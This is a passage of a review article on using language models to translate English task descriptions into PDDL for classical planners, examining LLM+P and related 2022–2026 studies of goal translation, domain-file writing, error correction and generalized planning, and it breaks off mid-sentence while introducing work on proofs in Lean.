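# LLM+P and the case for language models as translators into the planning language PDDL

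## Classical planning, PDDL and what language models could do by early 2023

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for sequences of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Its programs, called planners, do things like work out delivery rounds for mobile robots. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built the best-known early planner, STRIPS, at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971. Since 1998 most researchers have written their planning tasks in a standard language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues designed for the first International Planning Competition.

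Few people outside the field can write PDDL. Large language models, which generate text by predicting how a given text continues, can turn English into formal notation. In 2023 several groups proposed using them only to translate the user's task into PDDL, with a planner then finding the plan. LLM+P, from Peter Stone's group at the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues, is the best-known version. Judging such a proposal requires knowing what input planners need and what they guarantee about the plans they produce.

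### A planning task and its two files

Classical planning is the plainest form of the problem. The planner has a complete description of the starting situation, and every action has exactly one outcome. Silver, Hariprasad and colleagues (2022), in *PDDL Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, set out the usual definitions. A state *s* is a set of facts. An action *a* has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can execute it, and effects, which divide into facts it adds and facts it deletes. If *s* contains all the preconditions of *a*, executing *a* produces the new state

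*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

A task consists of the available actions, an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is executed and every goal fact holds at the end.

Blocksworld is the field's standard toy example. A robot hand rearranges blocks on a table, one at a time, and can only lift a block with nothing on top of it. PDDL splits such a task into a domain file, with the general rules, and a problem file, with the particular case. A copy of the Blocksworld domain file on the website of Chalmers, a Swedish university, declares five predicates (`on`, `ontable`, `clear`, `handempty` and `holding`) and four actions (`pick-up`, `put-down`, `stack` and `unstack`). With more readable variable names, `stack` looks like this:

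```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?block ?target)
  :precondition (and (clear ?target) (holding ?block))
  :effect (and (on ?block ?target) (clear ?block) (handempty)
               (not (clear ?target)) (not (holding ?block))))
```

The effects marked `not` are the deletions. The problem file below adapts an example from course slides at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). A blue block sits on a green one, which sits on a red one, and the user wants the order reversed.

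```
(define (problem reverse-tower)
  (:domain blocks)
  (:objects red green blue)
  (:init (ontable red) (on green red) (on blue green)
         (clear blue) (handempty))
  (:goal (and (on red green) (on green blue))))
```

A planner that reads both files can return this plan:

```
1 (unstack blue green)
2 (put-down blue)
3 (unstack green red)
4 (stack green blue)
5 (pick-up red)
6 (stack red green)
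```

Steps 1 and 2 move the blue block to the table, because the hand cannot lift the green block while the blue one is on it. After step 3, the hand holds the green block, and the red and blue blocks are on the table with nothing on top of them. This satisfies the preconditions of step 4, `(holding green)` and `(clear blue)`. Step 4 deletes those two facts and adds `(on green blue)`, `(clear green)` and `(handempty)`. Steps 5 and 6 put the red block on top. No shorter plan exists, since all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

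Anyone can solve this by eye, but the problem quickly gets harder as blocks are added. Three blocks can be arranged on the table in 13 ways, and ten blocks in about 59 million. Most leading planners search forward from the initial state using a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal that the planner computes from the PDDL itself.

### What a planner guarantees

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. An *optimal* planner returns a lowest-cost plan, which is a shortest plan when all actions cost the same. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives soundness and completeness as its main reason for using classical planners.

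A complete planner still needs enough time and memory to find a plan, and hard tasks exhaust both. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested three strong planners with half an hour and 8 GiB of memory per task, and the best solved 234 of 360 tasks. Finding an optimal plan is even harder, so many planners accept any valid plan.

A more important limit for LLM+P and similar methods is that all of these guarantees cover only the two files. If someone leaves `(clear ?target)` out of the preconditions of `stack`, a sound planner may return a plan that puts a block on top of one that already has another block on it. The plan is valid under the faulty rules but fails on a real table. A plan validator such as VAL, which checks plans step by step, would also accept the plan because it uses the same files.

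A planner does not interpret the names in PDDL files. If someone replaces `red` with `x17` throughout, the planner returns the same plan with `x17` in it. Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models* that names make no difference to standard planners but matter a great deal to people and, they expected, to language models. The planner cannot check whether `(on red green)` matches what the user meant, so the person or program writing the file has to get that right.

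### Language models as planners in 2022

Before translation caught on, researchers asked language models for plans directly. These experiments, like nearly all the later ones on translation, relied on in-context examples, which are worked examples that the experimenter places in the prompt before the new task. The model's parameters don't change; it continues a text that now contains a pattern to follow. Researchers call a prompt without examples zero-shot and one with *n* examples *n*-shot.

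Liu and colleagues described a five-block task to GPT-4 in English and asked for the problem file. Without an example, GPT-4 used a predicate `empty` that the domain did not contain and omitted the fact that the bottom block was on the table. The prompt did not include the domain file's name for an empty hand, so GPT-4 had to guess the predicate, but omitting the block's position was a mistake. When they added one other five-block task and its problem file to the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a file that the planner could solve.

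The most discouraging results on planning itself came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) gave each model the rules of Blocksworld in English and an example task with its plan, then asked for a plan for a new task. A program converted each answer into formal actions, and a validator checked them. GPT-3 produced a valid plan for 3 of 500 tasks. Instruct-GPT3, a version trained to follow instructions, did so for 25 of 500, and the open model BLOOM for 1 of 200. Of 50 people who each tried one of the tasks, 39 found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were optimal. The human study was small and preliminary and paid a bonus for success, but the gap is much too wide for these factors to explain.

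The models did better on tasks they could solve by copying the example's plan. GPT-3 succeeded 77% of the time when the new task only reordered the example's goal facts. It succeeded 22% of the time when the example stated only part of the goal and the new prompt stated all of it, even though the same plan would still have worked.

Silver and colleagues, at MIT, confirmed the Blocksworld result but found more mixed results across 18 domains. They used Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, and prompted it in PDDL with two solved problems followed by a new one. In their best set-up, a program replaced each invalid action that Codex proposed with the closest valid one. Codex then solved all ten test problems in three domains, between one and three in five domains, and none in the other ten, including Blocksworld. On average, it solved 22% of the problems, compared with 99% for Fast Downward,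 a leading classical planner.

One of the three successes was Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms. Codex solved a 26-ball problem that took 77 actions, though the plan repeats a single routine: pick, pick, move, drop, drop. In Blocksworld, it did not account for the need to build towers from the bottom up. Codex also relied on the English words in the PDDL. In a domain about getting dressed, which the team had invented so that Codex could not have seen it in training, it solved eight of ten problems without the correcting program, but none once random English words replaced the names.

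The prompts to Codex left out the definitions of the actions, so the model had to infer the rules from two solutions. This makes the comparison with Fast Downward a little unfair, but preliminary runs that included the definitions went no better. Using Codex's faulty plans as starting points for a planner's search reduced the number of search nodes in most domains, but quadrupled it in one.

All of this describes the models of 2022. Of the 360 tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-3.5 solved none, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than any of the planners.

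### Dividing the labour

Collins, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Structured, flexible, and robust*, had already combined a language model with a planner, in a method they called "parse-and-solve". They generated English descriptions of object-stacking tasks from a simple grammar. Codex translated each description into an initial state and a goal in PDDL, and a search-based planner then looked for a plan. For comparison, another language model, GPT-Neo, wrote plans directly. The tasks had three levels of difficulty: a goal with one household object, the same goal with one added constraint involving an unusual object, and the same goal with four such constraints.

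Parse-and-solve did clearly better at every grade, and GPT-Neo solved none of the most constrained tasks. This is encouraging, but the experiment compared two different models as well as two methods, so some of the gap may reflect Codex being the stronger model. Parse-and-solve also got worse as constraints were added. Collins and colleagues suspected that the translation step might struggle with unfamiliar combinations, a concern that applies to every later system of this type.

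The idea still appealed because language models translate well and their training data probably included plenty of PDDL. Silver and colleagues found that Codex, given the opening of the Blocksworld domain file, would write the rest. PDDL is also declarative, so its author states what should be true and the planner works out the steps. Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, a survey of about 80 papers, regard this as a better match for language models than step-by-step programming. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models* that a PDDL goal is also short enough for a person or a program to check before planning starts.

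English instructions leave out much that a PDDL goal has to state. Xie and colleagues give the example "make a tomato sandwich", which implies, without saying so, that the tomato is sliced and goes between two slices of bread.

### What the model writes, and how to tell whether it is right

Studies of translation differ in how much the model has to write. In goal translation, which Xie and colleagues tested, a person supplies the domain file, the objects and the initial state, and the model writes only the goal, which is two facts in the tower task. In LLM+P, the model writes the whole problem file, so it must also list the objects and describe the initial state completely, including facts a user may think too obvious to mention.

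Other systems ask the model to write the domain file, which defines the predicates and actions. Tantakoun and colleagues judge this harder than specifying a single task. Mistakes also do more damage, because a wrong precondition can spoil plans for every task in the domain, rather than the one plan that a wrong goal would spoil. LLM+P avoids this difficulty by assuming that a human expert has already written the domain file.

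Studies also differ in what they count as success, so readers have to be careful with their percentages. The weakest requirement is that the file *parses*, meaning that the planner can read it without an error. A missing bracket or a wrong name is enough to fail. The UMBC slides call an empty hand `arm-empty` where the Chalmers file has `handempty`, so a problem file written for one domain file will not work with the other.

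A file is *solvable* if a planner can find a plan for it, and some files that parse are not solvable. For example, removing `(ontable red)` from the initial state of the tower task leaves only correct PDDL, but `pick-up` requires its block to be on the table, so the hand can never lift the red block and no plan exists. Errors like this are at least easy to notice, because the planner returns no plan.

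The user needs the translation to be *faithful*, meaning that it describes the task they stated. If `(on green blue)` is instead missing from the goal, the file still parses and the planner solves it, perhaps by leaving the green block on the table and putting the red one on top. A validator approves the plan, but the user gets a tower of two blocks with the blue one beside it. A faithful translation can also be unsolvable, as when a user asks for red on green and green on red at once. On the *Planetarium* benchmark (Zuo, Velez and colleagues, 2024), 94.4% of GPT-4o's problem descriptions were valid and seemed correct, but only 24.8% were correct.

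## The 2023 translation experiments: goals in Xie et al., whole problems in LLM+P

In February 2023, Xie and colleagues at the National University of Singapore tested goal translation, the smallest useful part of the job, in which the model writes only the goal. In nearly all their tests, the prompt contained one worked example. They used the two variants of GPT-3.5 that had done best in early trials, `code-davinci-002` for Blocksworld and `text-davinci-003` for household tasks. When they asked for plans instead of goals in preliminary tests, the success rate was 0% on most tasks.

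### Translating goals

The Blocksworld part had seven kinds of task, with 4, 8 or 12 coloured blocks. The household part, ALFRED-L, had thirteen kinds and was a simplified version of ALFRED, a benchmark for robots that follow instructions around the home. Some instructions stated the goal explicitly ("Put a sliced apple on the plate"). Others required counting books in boxes, working out which sofa an object was on, or knowing what setting a table for two involves. Xie and colleagues built the Blocksworld instructions from templates, so the English was much more regular than what people type.

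Xie et al. scored the goal against the instruction, so their figures measure faithfulness and not just solvability. Under strict scoring, a Blocksworld goal had to put each stack in the right order and state that its bottom block was on the table and its top block was clear. Loose scoring required the right order but only one of the other two facts. For household tasks, loose scoring required the facts the user had asked for, and strict scoring also ruled out unnecessary ones.

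| Instruction | Strict score |
|---|---|
| **Blocksworld** | |
| Every block's position spelled out | 98.67% |
| Blocks of each stack listed in order, from the top or from the bottom | 52.17% |
| One stack with a given number of blocks | 57.33% |
| A given number of equal stacks | 55% |
| Positions spelled out, but several blocks share a colour | 14.5% |
| **Household** | |
| Everything spelled out | 100% |
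| Set the table for two | 100% |
| Move an object to the box with two books | 96% |
| Move an object to the box with three books | 74% |
| Put an object on the sofa with a certain book, which is in a box | 59% |
| The same, with the book in a box inside another box | 53% |
| Clean up the kitchen | 35% |

The kitchen score depends partly on the scoring criteria. It was 90% under loose scoring, which did not require the sink, microwave and oven to be empty.

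The drop from 98.67% to 52.17% is more surprising, because both kinds of instruction describe the stacks completely. Xie and colleagues traced it to the worked example, whose goal described each stack from the table upwards. The model scored 74.67% when the instruction also ran from bottom to top, but only 29.67% when it ran from top to bottom. When they reversed the order of the facts in the example, the top-to-bottom score rose to 78%. The order of facts doesn't change the meaning of a PDDL goal, so the model seems to have been matching one sequence to another without working out which block was on which.

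The model's copying was more obvious when the instruction asked for a number of equal stacks. With four blocks, every instruction asked for two stacks, the same number as in the example, and the model scored 94%. With eight blocks, the example had four stacks and the instruction asked for two or four, and the score fell to 51%. With twelve blocks, there were four possible numbers of stacks, and the score fell to 20%. A program that always copied the number of stacks in the example would score 100% with four blocks, about 50% with eight and about 25% with twelve. Adding a second example with a different number of stacks barely changed the eight- and twelve-block scores.

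The success rate also depended on the size of the example. For twelve-block goals, it was 32% with a four-block example, 80% with an eight-block one and 99% with a twelve-block one. Larger examples even helped with four-block goals, where the rate rose from 67% to 100%.

To find out where translation went wrong, Xie and colleagues replaced the instruction with questions about the problem file. The model could list the blocks, but on yes-or-no questions about the predicates, such as whether one block was on another, it was right only about 40–60% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. They took this as a sign that the model did not understand the physical meaning of the predicates and was building its goals by imitating the example.

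That fits the copying, but the questions are weak evidence. The worked example in the prompt still paired an instruction with a PDDL goal, which is a poor guide to answering yes or no, and the team asked the questions in only about 7% of cases. The household results are stronger evidence. When the model failed to move an object to the box with more books, it could still identify that box 93% of the time but named it as the destination only 29% of the time, so it often had the relevant fact and did not use it.

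The model also wrote goals for instructions that made no sense. When told to put two oranges on the table in a scene with no oranges, it made up `Orange_1` and `Orange_2`. When told to put a sliced plate on the table, it added a requirement that the plate be sliced, although it answered "No" when asked directly whether a plate can be sliced. Adding a request to ask a question if the goal was not achievable fixed the orange error but not the plate error. In another task, the model was told to put one book next to another, and it wrote a goal that moved both books unless the instruction also said not to move the second. That goal is technically correct and a planner would accept it, but few users would want it.

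Later models are much better at noticing impossible requests. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025 on 90 informally written goals, half of which the given domain could not express. All six models handled 92–96% of the goals correctly.

Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 was far better at translating than at planning and could often fill in what an instruction left out. They also concluded that translation sometimes requires reasoning about numbers and space, which the model lacked, and they advised against simply connecting it to a planner. They worried most about robots in specialised factories or care work, where the tasks are less common and the model's training text would help less.

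### How LLM+P works

Two months later, Liu and colleagues asked the model for the entire problem file, and they were much more optimistic. They argued that language models are bad at planning but good at translating, and that PDDL can be treated as another language, so rewriting an English description in PDDL is a kind of machine translation. They compared planners with calculators, arguing that a model doesn't need training on every possible sum if it can pass the sum to a tool that always gets it right, and that the same applies to planning.

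In LLM+P, the language model writes the problem file, a classical planner finds the plan, and the language model turns the plan into English.

Liu and colleagues state three assumptions. A chatbot must detect when a conversation calls for planning, which they leave to future research. Someone must supply a domain file, and also a simple example task for that domain, written both in English and as a problem file. The last two assumptions matter most in practice because they keep a PDDL expert in the process. For a robot bartender, the expert would define what the robot can do with glasses, shakers and ingredients, and customers could then order new cocktails in English. The expert does this work once per domain rather than once per task, but LLM+P cannot help with a kind of task that nobody has modelled.

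The five-block task described earlier is a good test of the division of labour because Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to solve it directly. The blocks start in one tower, ordered b5, b3, b4, b2, b1 from top to bottom. The user wants b4 on b1, b1 on b2, and b3 on b5. GPT-4 proposed six moves, but the fourth puts b2 on b5 when b3 is already there.

The problem file that GPT-4 wrote without an example had the goal and all the `on` facts right. However, it used a made-up predicate, `empty`, omitted b1's position, and gave the blocks a type that the domain file does not declare. Correcting the names would let the planner read the file but not solve it, since the robot can pick up b1 only if the file places it on the table. With an example in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a file that the planner solved in twelve actions, or six moves. Five of these moves are the same as in GPT-4's own plan, and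 the only difference is that the planner puts b2 on the table instead of on b5.

### Results in seven domains

Liu and colleagues tested the method on seven domains from planning competitions, with 20 tasks in each. The GPT-4 results below come from the paper's September 2023 revision and are given as numbers of tasks. The planner, Fast Downward, had 200 seconds per task. For comparison, they also had GPT-4 plan on its own, giving it the rules in English and an example task with its plan.

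| Domain | What the task involves | GPT-4 alone, any valid plan | LLM+P, optimal plan | LLM+P, any plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | Mixing cocktails | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Blocksworld | Rearranging blocks | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Floortile | Painting patterns on a tiled floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers | Carrying balls between rooms | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Storage | Moving crates into a depot with hoists | 5 | 17 | 17 |
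| Termes | Building structures from blocks on a grid | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Tyreworld | Replacing flat tyres | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| **Total, out of 140** | | **24** | **64** | **97** |

LLM+P solved 69% of the tasks, and GPT-4 alone solved 17%. LLM+P solved more tasks in every domain except Floortile, where neither solved any.

In the abstract, however, Liu and colleagues claim that LLM+P provides optimal solutions for most problems, though 64 out of 140 is only 46%. The claim is closer to the truth for an earlier version of the paper, in which `text-davinci-003` wrote the files and the planner solved about 93 of the 140 tasks. Even there, they acknowledged that some plans might not be optimal because of the time limit. Switching to GPT-4 added only about four solved tasks, so a better language model seems to have made little difference overall.

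The optimal plans in Barman and Tyreworld are missing because the planner ran out of time, not because the translation failed. The planner found a plan for all 20 Barman tasks and 18 of the Tyreworld tasks, so the files were good enough to plan with. More time or a faster planner could produce the optimal plans without any change to the language model.

Liu and colleagues also used the method to plan a household tidying task for a real robot. LLM+P found a plan with a cost of 22, while GPT-4's own plan had a cost of 31. A single task is weak evidence of how often the method would help a robot, but this one illustrates why someone might want an optimal plan and not just a valid one.

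The failure in Floortile came from translation. GPT-4's problem files left tiles disconnected from one another, so the planner could not move the robots across the floor. Agarwal and Sreepathy (2024), in *TIC*, explain why this domain is so hard to translate. The English description lists the tiles in a grid, gives the robots' positions and states the pattern to paint. A reader can see which tiles are neighbours, but the problem file needs explicit facts for up, down, left and right. One of their examples, a floor of five rows and three columns with two robots, needs 44 of these facts, plus 13 more to state that the unoccupied tiles are clear, and none of them are in the English text.

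Such omissions are hard to reconcile with the idea of translation as rewriting a text in another language, because the model also has to infer facts, and it can't leave any out. Older models did better on Floortile, though it is unclear why. In the earlier version of LLM+P, `text-davinci-003` succeeded on about 53% of the tasks, and Agarwal and Sreepathy got 27% from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0% from GPT-4 with the same method.

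Agarwal and Sreepathy's solution was to have GPT-4 write only a short logical description of what the text stated and let a reasoning program derive the remaining facts, such as which tiles were neighbours. When given an example for each of the seven domains, the method produced problem files that all matched the reference files. Its accuracy comes partly from extra work by an expert, who must write rules for deriving the missing facts in each domain.

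### What the example contributes

Without the example task, LLM+P solved no problems in any domain. Liu and colleagues conclude that the example is crucial. This is true of their set-up, but the set-up exaggerates the example's importance because the prompt described the domain only in English. Without an example, GPT-4 had to guess the predicate names, as it did in the five-block task.

Xie and colleagues did put the domain file in the prompt, and removing the example lowered their scores much less than it did in LLM+P. Strict scores fell from 99% to 95% for placing one object next to another, from 96% to 72% for finding the box with two books, and from 74% to 43% for finding the box with three. The comparison is rough because the models were different and the task was easier, but it suggests that much of what the example supplied in LLM+P was vocabulary.

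The model also made mistakes that correct predicate names would not have fixed. Liu and colleagues print a failed file for a task with three hubs, three flat tyres and three intact ones. The model wrote one object of each kind instead of three, and listed the intact tyre as already inflated, contrary to the description.

### Comparing the files with the intended tasks

A script generated an English description and a reference problem file for each of the 140 tasks, so Liu and colleagues could have validated every plan against the reference file. They do not mention doing this in the setup section of the September revision. In a footnote to the earlier version, they write that validation software checked whether the generated problem file was correct, but they do not explain how. If a task counted as solved whenever the planner returned a plan, the 97 solved tasks are a count of solvable files,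 and fewer of the plans may have worked for the intended tasks. Silveira and Martins (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, find that counting solvable files and counting working plans can give very different results.

Agarwal and Sreepathy provide a partial check. They reran LLM+P on the same seven domains and compared each file with its reference, allowing for different object names. Averaged over three runs, about 90 of GPT-4's 140 files matched. That is not far below 97, but the two counts differ widely in some domains. In Storage, Liu and colleagues reported 17 solved tasks, but only 8 files matched in the new runs. In Termes, they reported 4 solved tasks, and about 11 files matched.

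The Storage figures suggest that some of the solved files did not describe the intended task correctly, but their plans were not necessarily wrong. If a file omits a connection between two areas that the hoist never needs, its plan may still work in the real depot. In Termes, some correct files may have been too hard for the planner to solve in the time allowed. The two teams may also have used different versions of GPT-4, which could explain part of the difference.

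Agarwal and Sreepathy then had GPT-3.5 reword the task descriptions, while the worked examples kept their original wording. The changes were mild. For instance, "robot3 is in room3" became "Robot 3 is in room 3", and some short sentences became longer. The share of GPT-4's files that matched fell from 95% to zero in Grippers. It also fell to zero in Storage, Termes and Tyreworld, but stayed at 100% in Barman and rose from 88% to 100% in Blocksworld. Because a single wrong fact makes a file fail the comparison, a fall to exactly zero suggests that GPT-4 repeated some mistake in every file, so the files may not have been much worse.

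Even so, this is the most direct evidence against the machine-translation argument, because a competent translator should be able to handle a rewording that preserves the meaning. With the logical description and the reasoning program, GPT-4's files matched the reference every time in all seven domains, so the reworded descriptions still contained the information it needed.

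## Kambhampati's error counts and the methods for correcting errors, from 2023

LLM+P leaves the domain file to a human expert. A month after it appeared, Guan, Sreedharan, Kambhampati and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could write that file too, in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*. They counted 59 errors in 41 actions, but still considered the files high-quality, partly because GPT-4 could fix every error once someone pointed it out.

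### GPT-4 as the author of the domain file

The experiment covered three domains. Two of them, Logistics and Tyreworld, come from planning competitions. Logistics involves moving packages by truck and aeroplane. The third domain, Household, involves a one-armed robot that slices, mashes, heats and vacuums.

GPT-4 wrote one PDDL action at a time. Each prompt described the domain and the action in English, and included two worked examples from Blocksworld and a list of the predicates defined so far. The list started empty, so GPT-4 had to invent every predicate and define it in English. After the last action, the team repeated the process with the full list, because GPT-4 might not define a predicate for a closed cupboard until it reached the action for opening one.

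Graduate students who knew PDDL then corrected the files, and each correction counted as an error. The size column gives the number of parameters and literals in the corrected file. A literal is a predicate or its negation in a precondition or effect.

| Domain | Actions | Size | GPT-4 errors | GPT-3.5 Turbo errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 | at least 218 |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
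| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 | at least 94 |
| **Total** | **41** | **433** | **59** | **at least 350** |

GPT-4 made about one error for every five parameters and literals in Household, but only one for every 27 in the two competition domains. Household's stricter physical rules may explain some of the difference, and GPT-4 may also have seen the competition domains in training. Anyone who wants a model to write a domain file probably has a new domain, so the Household rate is the more realistic guide.

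Only three of the 59 errors were in syntax, and the other 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. The syntax count leaves out simple mistakes that the team's scripts caught and sent back to GPT-4, such as giving a new predicate a name already in use. Those mistakes are easy to fix, though, and the factual errors are the main problem.

In one of them, GPT-4 left out the condition that nothing may be on top of an object when the robot picks it up from a piece of furniture. A planner using this file could produce a plan in which the robot takes a plate from under a pile of bowls. The English description did not mention the condition, so GPT-4 had to infer it. But one of the Blocksworld examples in the prompt, an action for picking up a block, required the block to be clear.

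### Corrections from a validator and from people

For syntax errors, the validator VAL produced a short message, such as one about a parameter of the wrong type, and GPT-4 rewrote the action. A person had to point out factual errors. GPT-4 can translate each action back into English for a user who does not know PDDL, and the user can reply in English, for example that food can no longer be picked up after mashing. Guan and colleagues added each message to the original conversation and had GPT-4 continue from there.

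GPT-4 corrected all 56 factual errors after 59 messages. In one case the user had to repeat a correction, and in two others GPT-4 introduced a new error while fixing the old one. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not correct all of these errors and sometimes added more.

This is an impressive result, but the feedback came from experts who already had a list of the errors. The result shows that GPT-4 can make corrections it is given, but not whether an ordinary user would know what to correct.

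Errors that rule out valid plans are easier to find than errors that allow invalid ones. GPT-4's action for slicing food required the food to be on a cutting board and directly on the furniture at the same time, which is impossible, so no plan could include slicing. In such cases, the team suggests asking the user for a plan that ought to work and having VAL find the first step that the file forbids. The missing condition for picking up a plate allows too much, so the planner still returns a plan, and the error goes unnoticed until someone reads the plan closely or carries it out and the bowls fall.

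### Planning with the corrected files

The team then used the corrected files to plan 27 Household tasks and 21 Logistics tasks. They supplied the initial states, and GPT-4 translated only the goals.

| Method | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4, with up to eight rounds of feedback from VAL | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward | 95% | 100% |

Once experts had corrected the rules, all of Fast Downward's failures came from errors in goal translation, which Xie and colleagues had studied. The abstract gives the number of solved tasks as 48, which is every task in both domains and conflicts with the 95% rate in Household. Perhaps it means that the domain files were good enough for all 48.

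These results support LLM+P's use of a planner, and the 53 Household errors show how much work its expert does. But Guan and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4 did two things better than the planner. Some instructions required a certain order, such as a fork first and then a plate. A classical goal describes only the final state, so the domain file would need extra predicates to express order. GPT-4's own plans always followed the order, even when they failed for other reasons. The planner also did odd things that the rules allowed, such as putting a knife on a toaster, which GPT-4 rarely did.

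### LLM-Modulo and the charge of pessimism

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) generalise from these observations and argue that language models cannot plan or check plans on their own. They also accuse Liu and colleagues, Xie and colleagues and others of "unwarranted pessimism" for treating models "only as glorified translators". In the abstract of another version, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), they call this view, a little more mildly, "perhaps over-pessimistic".

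Kambhampati and colleagues write that models are very good at changing formats, so their complaint is not that models translate badly. Kambhampati's conference tutorial from the same year, *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, lists "format changers" among the "sane roles" for models.

Kambhampati and his colleagues object to using a language model only as a translator. The model has a great deal of approximate knowledge about what actions do and what people prefer, and a pipeline that runs one way, from model to planner, makes little use of it. The user can also ask only for what the planner's language can express, and the planner's search may take too long.

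In LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics, which can include VAL, check correctness. Soft critics judge matters such as style and may be language models. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the loop continues until at least every hard critic accepts the plan. People help build the critics' models once per domain and clarify the request once per problem, but they do not take part in the loop. The accepted plans are as sound as the hard critics. Completeness depends on the model, because the loop can only find plans that the model eventually proposes.

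GPT-4 alone solved about a third of tasks in Blocksworld, and feedback from VAL raised the success rate to 82% within 15 rounds. With feedback, the rate reached 70% in Logistics, but only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld with misleading names. On a travel-planning benchmark with budgets and preferences, which is closer to the kind of planning the group has in mind, the feedback loop improved on earlier methods about sixfold. The success rate was still low, because the best earlier method had reached only 0.7% with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

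In the group's own figures from 2023, the planner did far better than GPT-4 with feedback from VAL on tasks that fit into PDDL. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this and write that a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient where it applies. So the two sides mostly disagree about tasks that PDDL cannot easily express, which LLM+P was never meant to handle. The word "only" is also a bit unfair to Liu and colleagues, who call writing the domain file automatically a valuable research question and hope to reduce the need for human input.

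### Automatic debugging when the PDDL is right

In May 2023, Silver, Dan and colleagues had GPT-4 start from PDDL and write a program. In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, GPT-4 receives a domain file and two example problems, with no English description of the task. It then writes a generalized plan, a Python program that should produce a plan for any task in the domain. The experiment shows how much automatic feedback can achieve when the PDDL is known to be right.

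The team used three prompts. The first asked for a summary of the domain, the second for a strategy that solves every problem without search, and the third for a Python function that implements the strategy. When the second prompt did not rule out search, GPT-4 tended to write a search program.

A script then ran the function on a small set of training tasks, usually ten. If it failed, GPT-4 received one of four kinds of feedback and tried again, up to four times:

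- If the program crashed, GPT-4 received Python's error report.
- If it ran for more than 30 seconds, GPT-4 received a note that it might be in an infinite loop, and where it had stopped.
- If the output was not a well-formed plan, GPT-4 received the faulty part and a list of the valid actions.
- If the plan was well formed but did not work, GPT-4 received VAL's explanation, such as an unmet precondition at a certain step.

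Crashes made up 40% of the errors, and plans that did not work made up another 34%. The table gives the share of larger, unseen tasks that the final programs solved, averaged over ten runs. In the last column, meaningless labels such as `predicate1` replaced all the names in the PDDL.

| Domain | Full method | Without debugging | Without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Ferry | 80% | 26% | 0% |
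| Forest | 100% | 62% | 11% |
| Gripper | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Heavy | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Miconic | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Spanner | 10% | 0% | 0% |

A program usually solved either all the test tasks or none, so the Delivery result means about nine runs in ten ended with a working program, compared with one in ten without debugging. Asking for a summary and a strategy first raised the score from 20% to 80% in Ferry but lowered it from 100% to 60% in Heavy.

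Debugging did not help when GPT-4 had misunderstood the domain. The team found that GPT-4 mostly made small, local changes to its code, which could not fix a wrong strategy. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, collecting spanners to tighten nuts. GPT-4 often assumed that the worker could walk back. In one failed program, the worker fetches a spanner, takes it to the nuts at the far end and returns for the next one. Miconic has lifts in several buildings, but the PDDL never mentions buildings. GPT-4 had to infer that some floors were not connected from facts about which floor is above which, and it often failed to do so.

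The last column is evidence against the idea that models understand PDDL as a formal language, in which names carry no meaning. GPT-4 evidently relied on the English words, as Codex had in 2022.

### From tested programs to proofs

The team correctly predicted that the next generation of models would probably solve Miconic. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, also addressed the wrong strategies directly. The model now writes its strategy as pseudocode, a structured outline of a program. It then follows the outline itself to solve a few small tasks, and VAL checks the resulting plans. If a plan fails, the model must explain which part of the outline caused the failure before revising it. The model writes Python only after this stage, and it may start again with a new version if debugging fails.

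With DeepSeek-V3.2, the programs solved 82% of tasks on average across 17 domains. The 2023 method solved 56% with the same model and 37% with the older GPT-4o, so both the newer model and the new method helped. The programs solved every task in Spanner, and one of the two main configurations solved every task in Miconic. An ordinary planner solved more tasks overall, 95% within the same 45 seconds. On tasks that both solved, the best programs were nearly always faster, and their plans were only about 10% longer.

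Stein and colleagues also looked more closely at the effect of names. In the seven domains from 2023, GPT-4o's programs solved 76% of tasks with the original names and 76% with names from a new but sensible story, such as a squirrel carrying nuts between trees instead of a ferry carrying cars. With meaningless labels, they solved 35%. This suggests that GPT-4o was not just recalling well-known domains, but relied on meaningful names.

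Passing tests does not prove that a program works for every task. In September 2026, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write both the program and a proof in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. For every initial state *s* and goal *g*, the proof has to establish that

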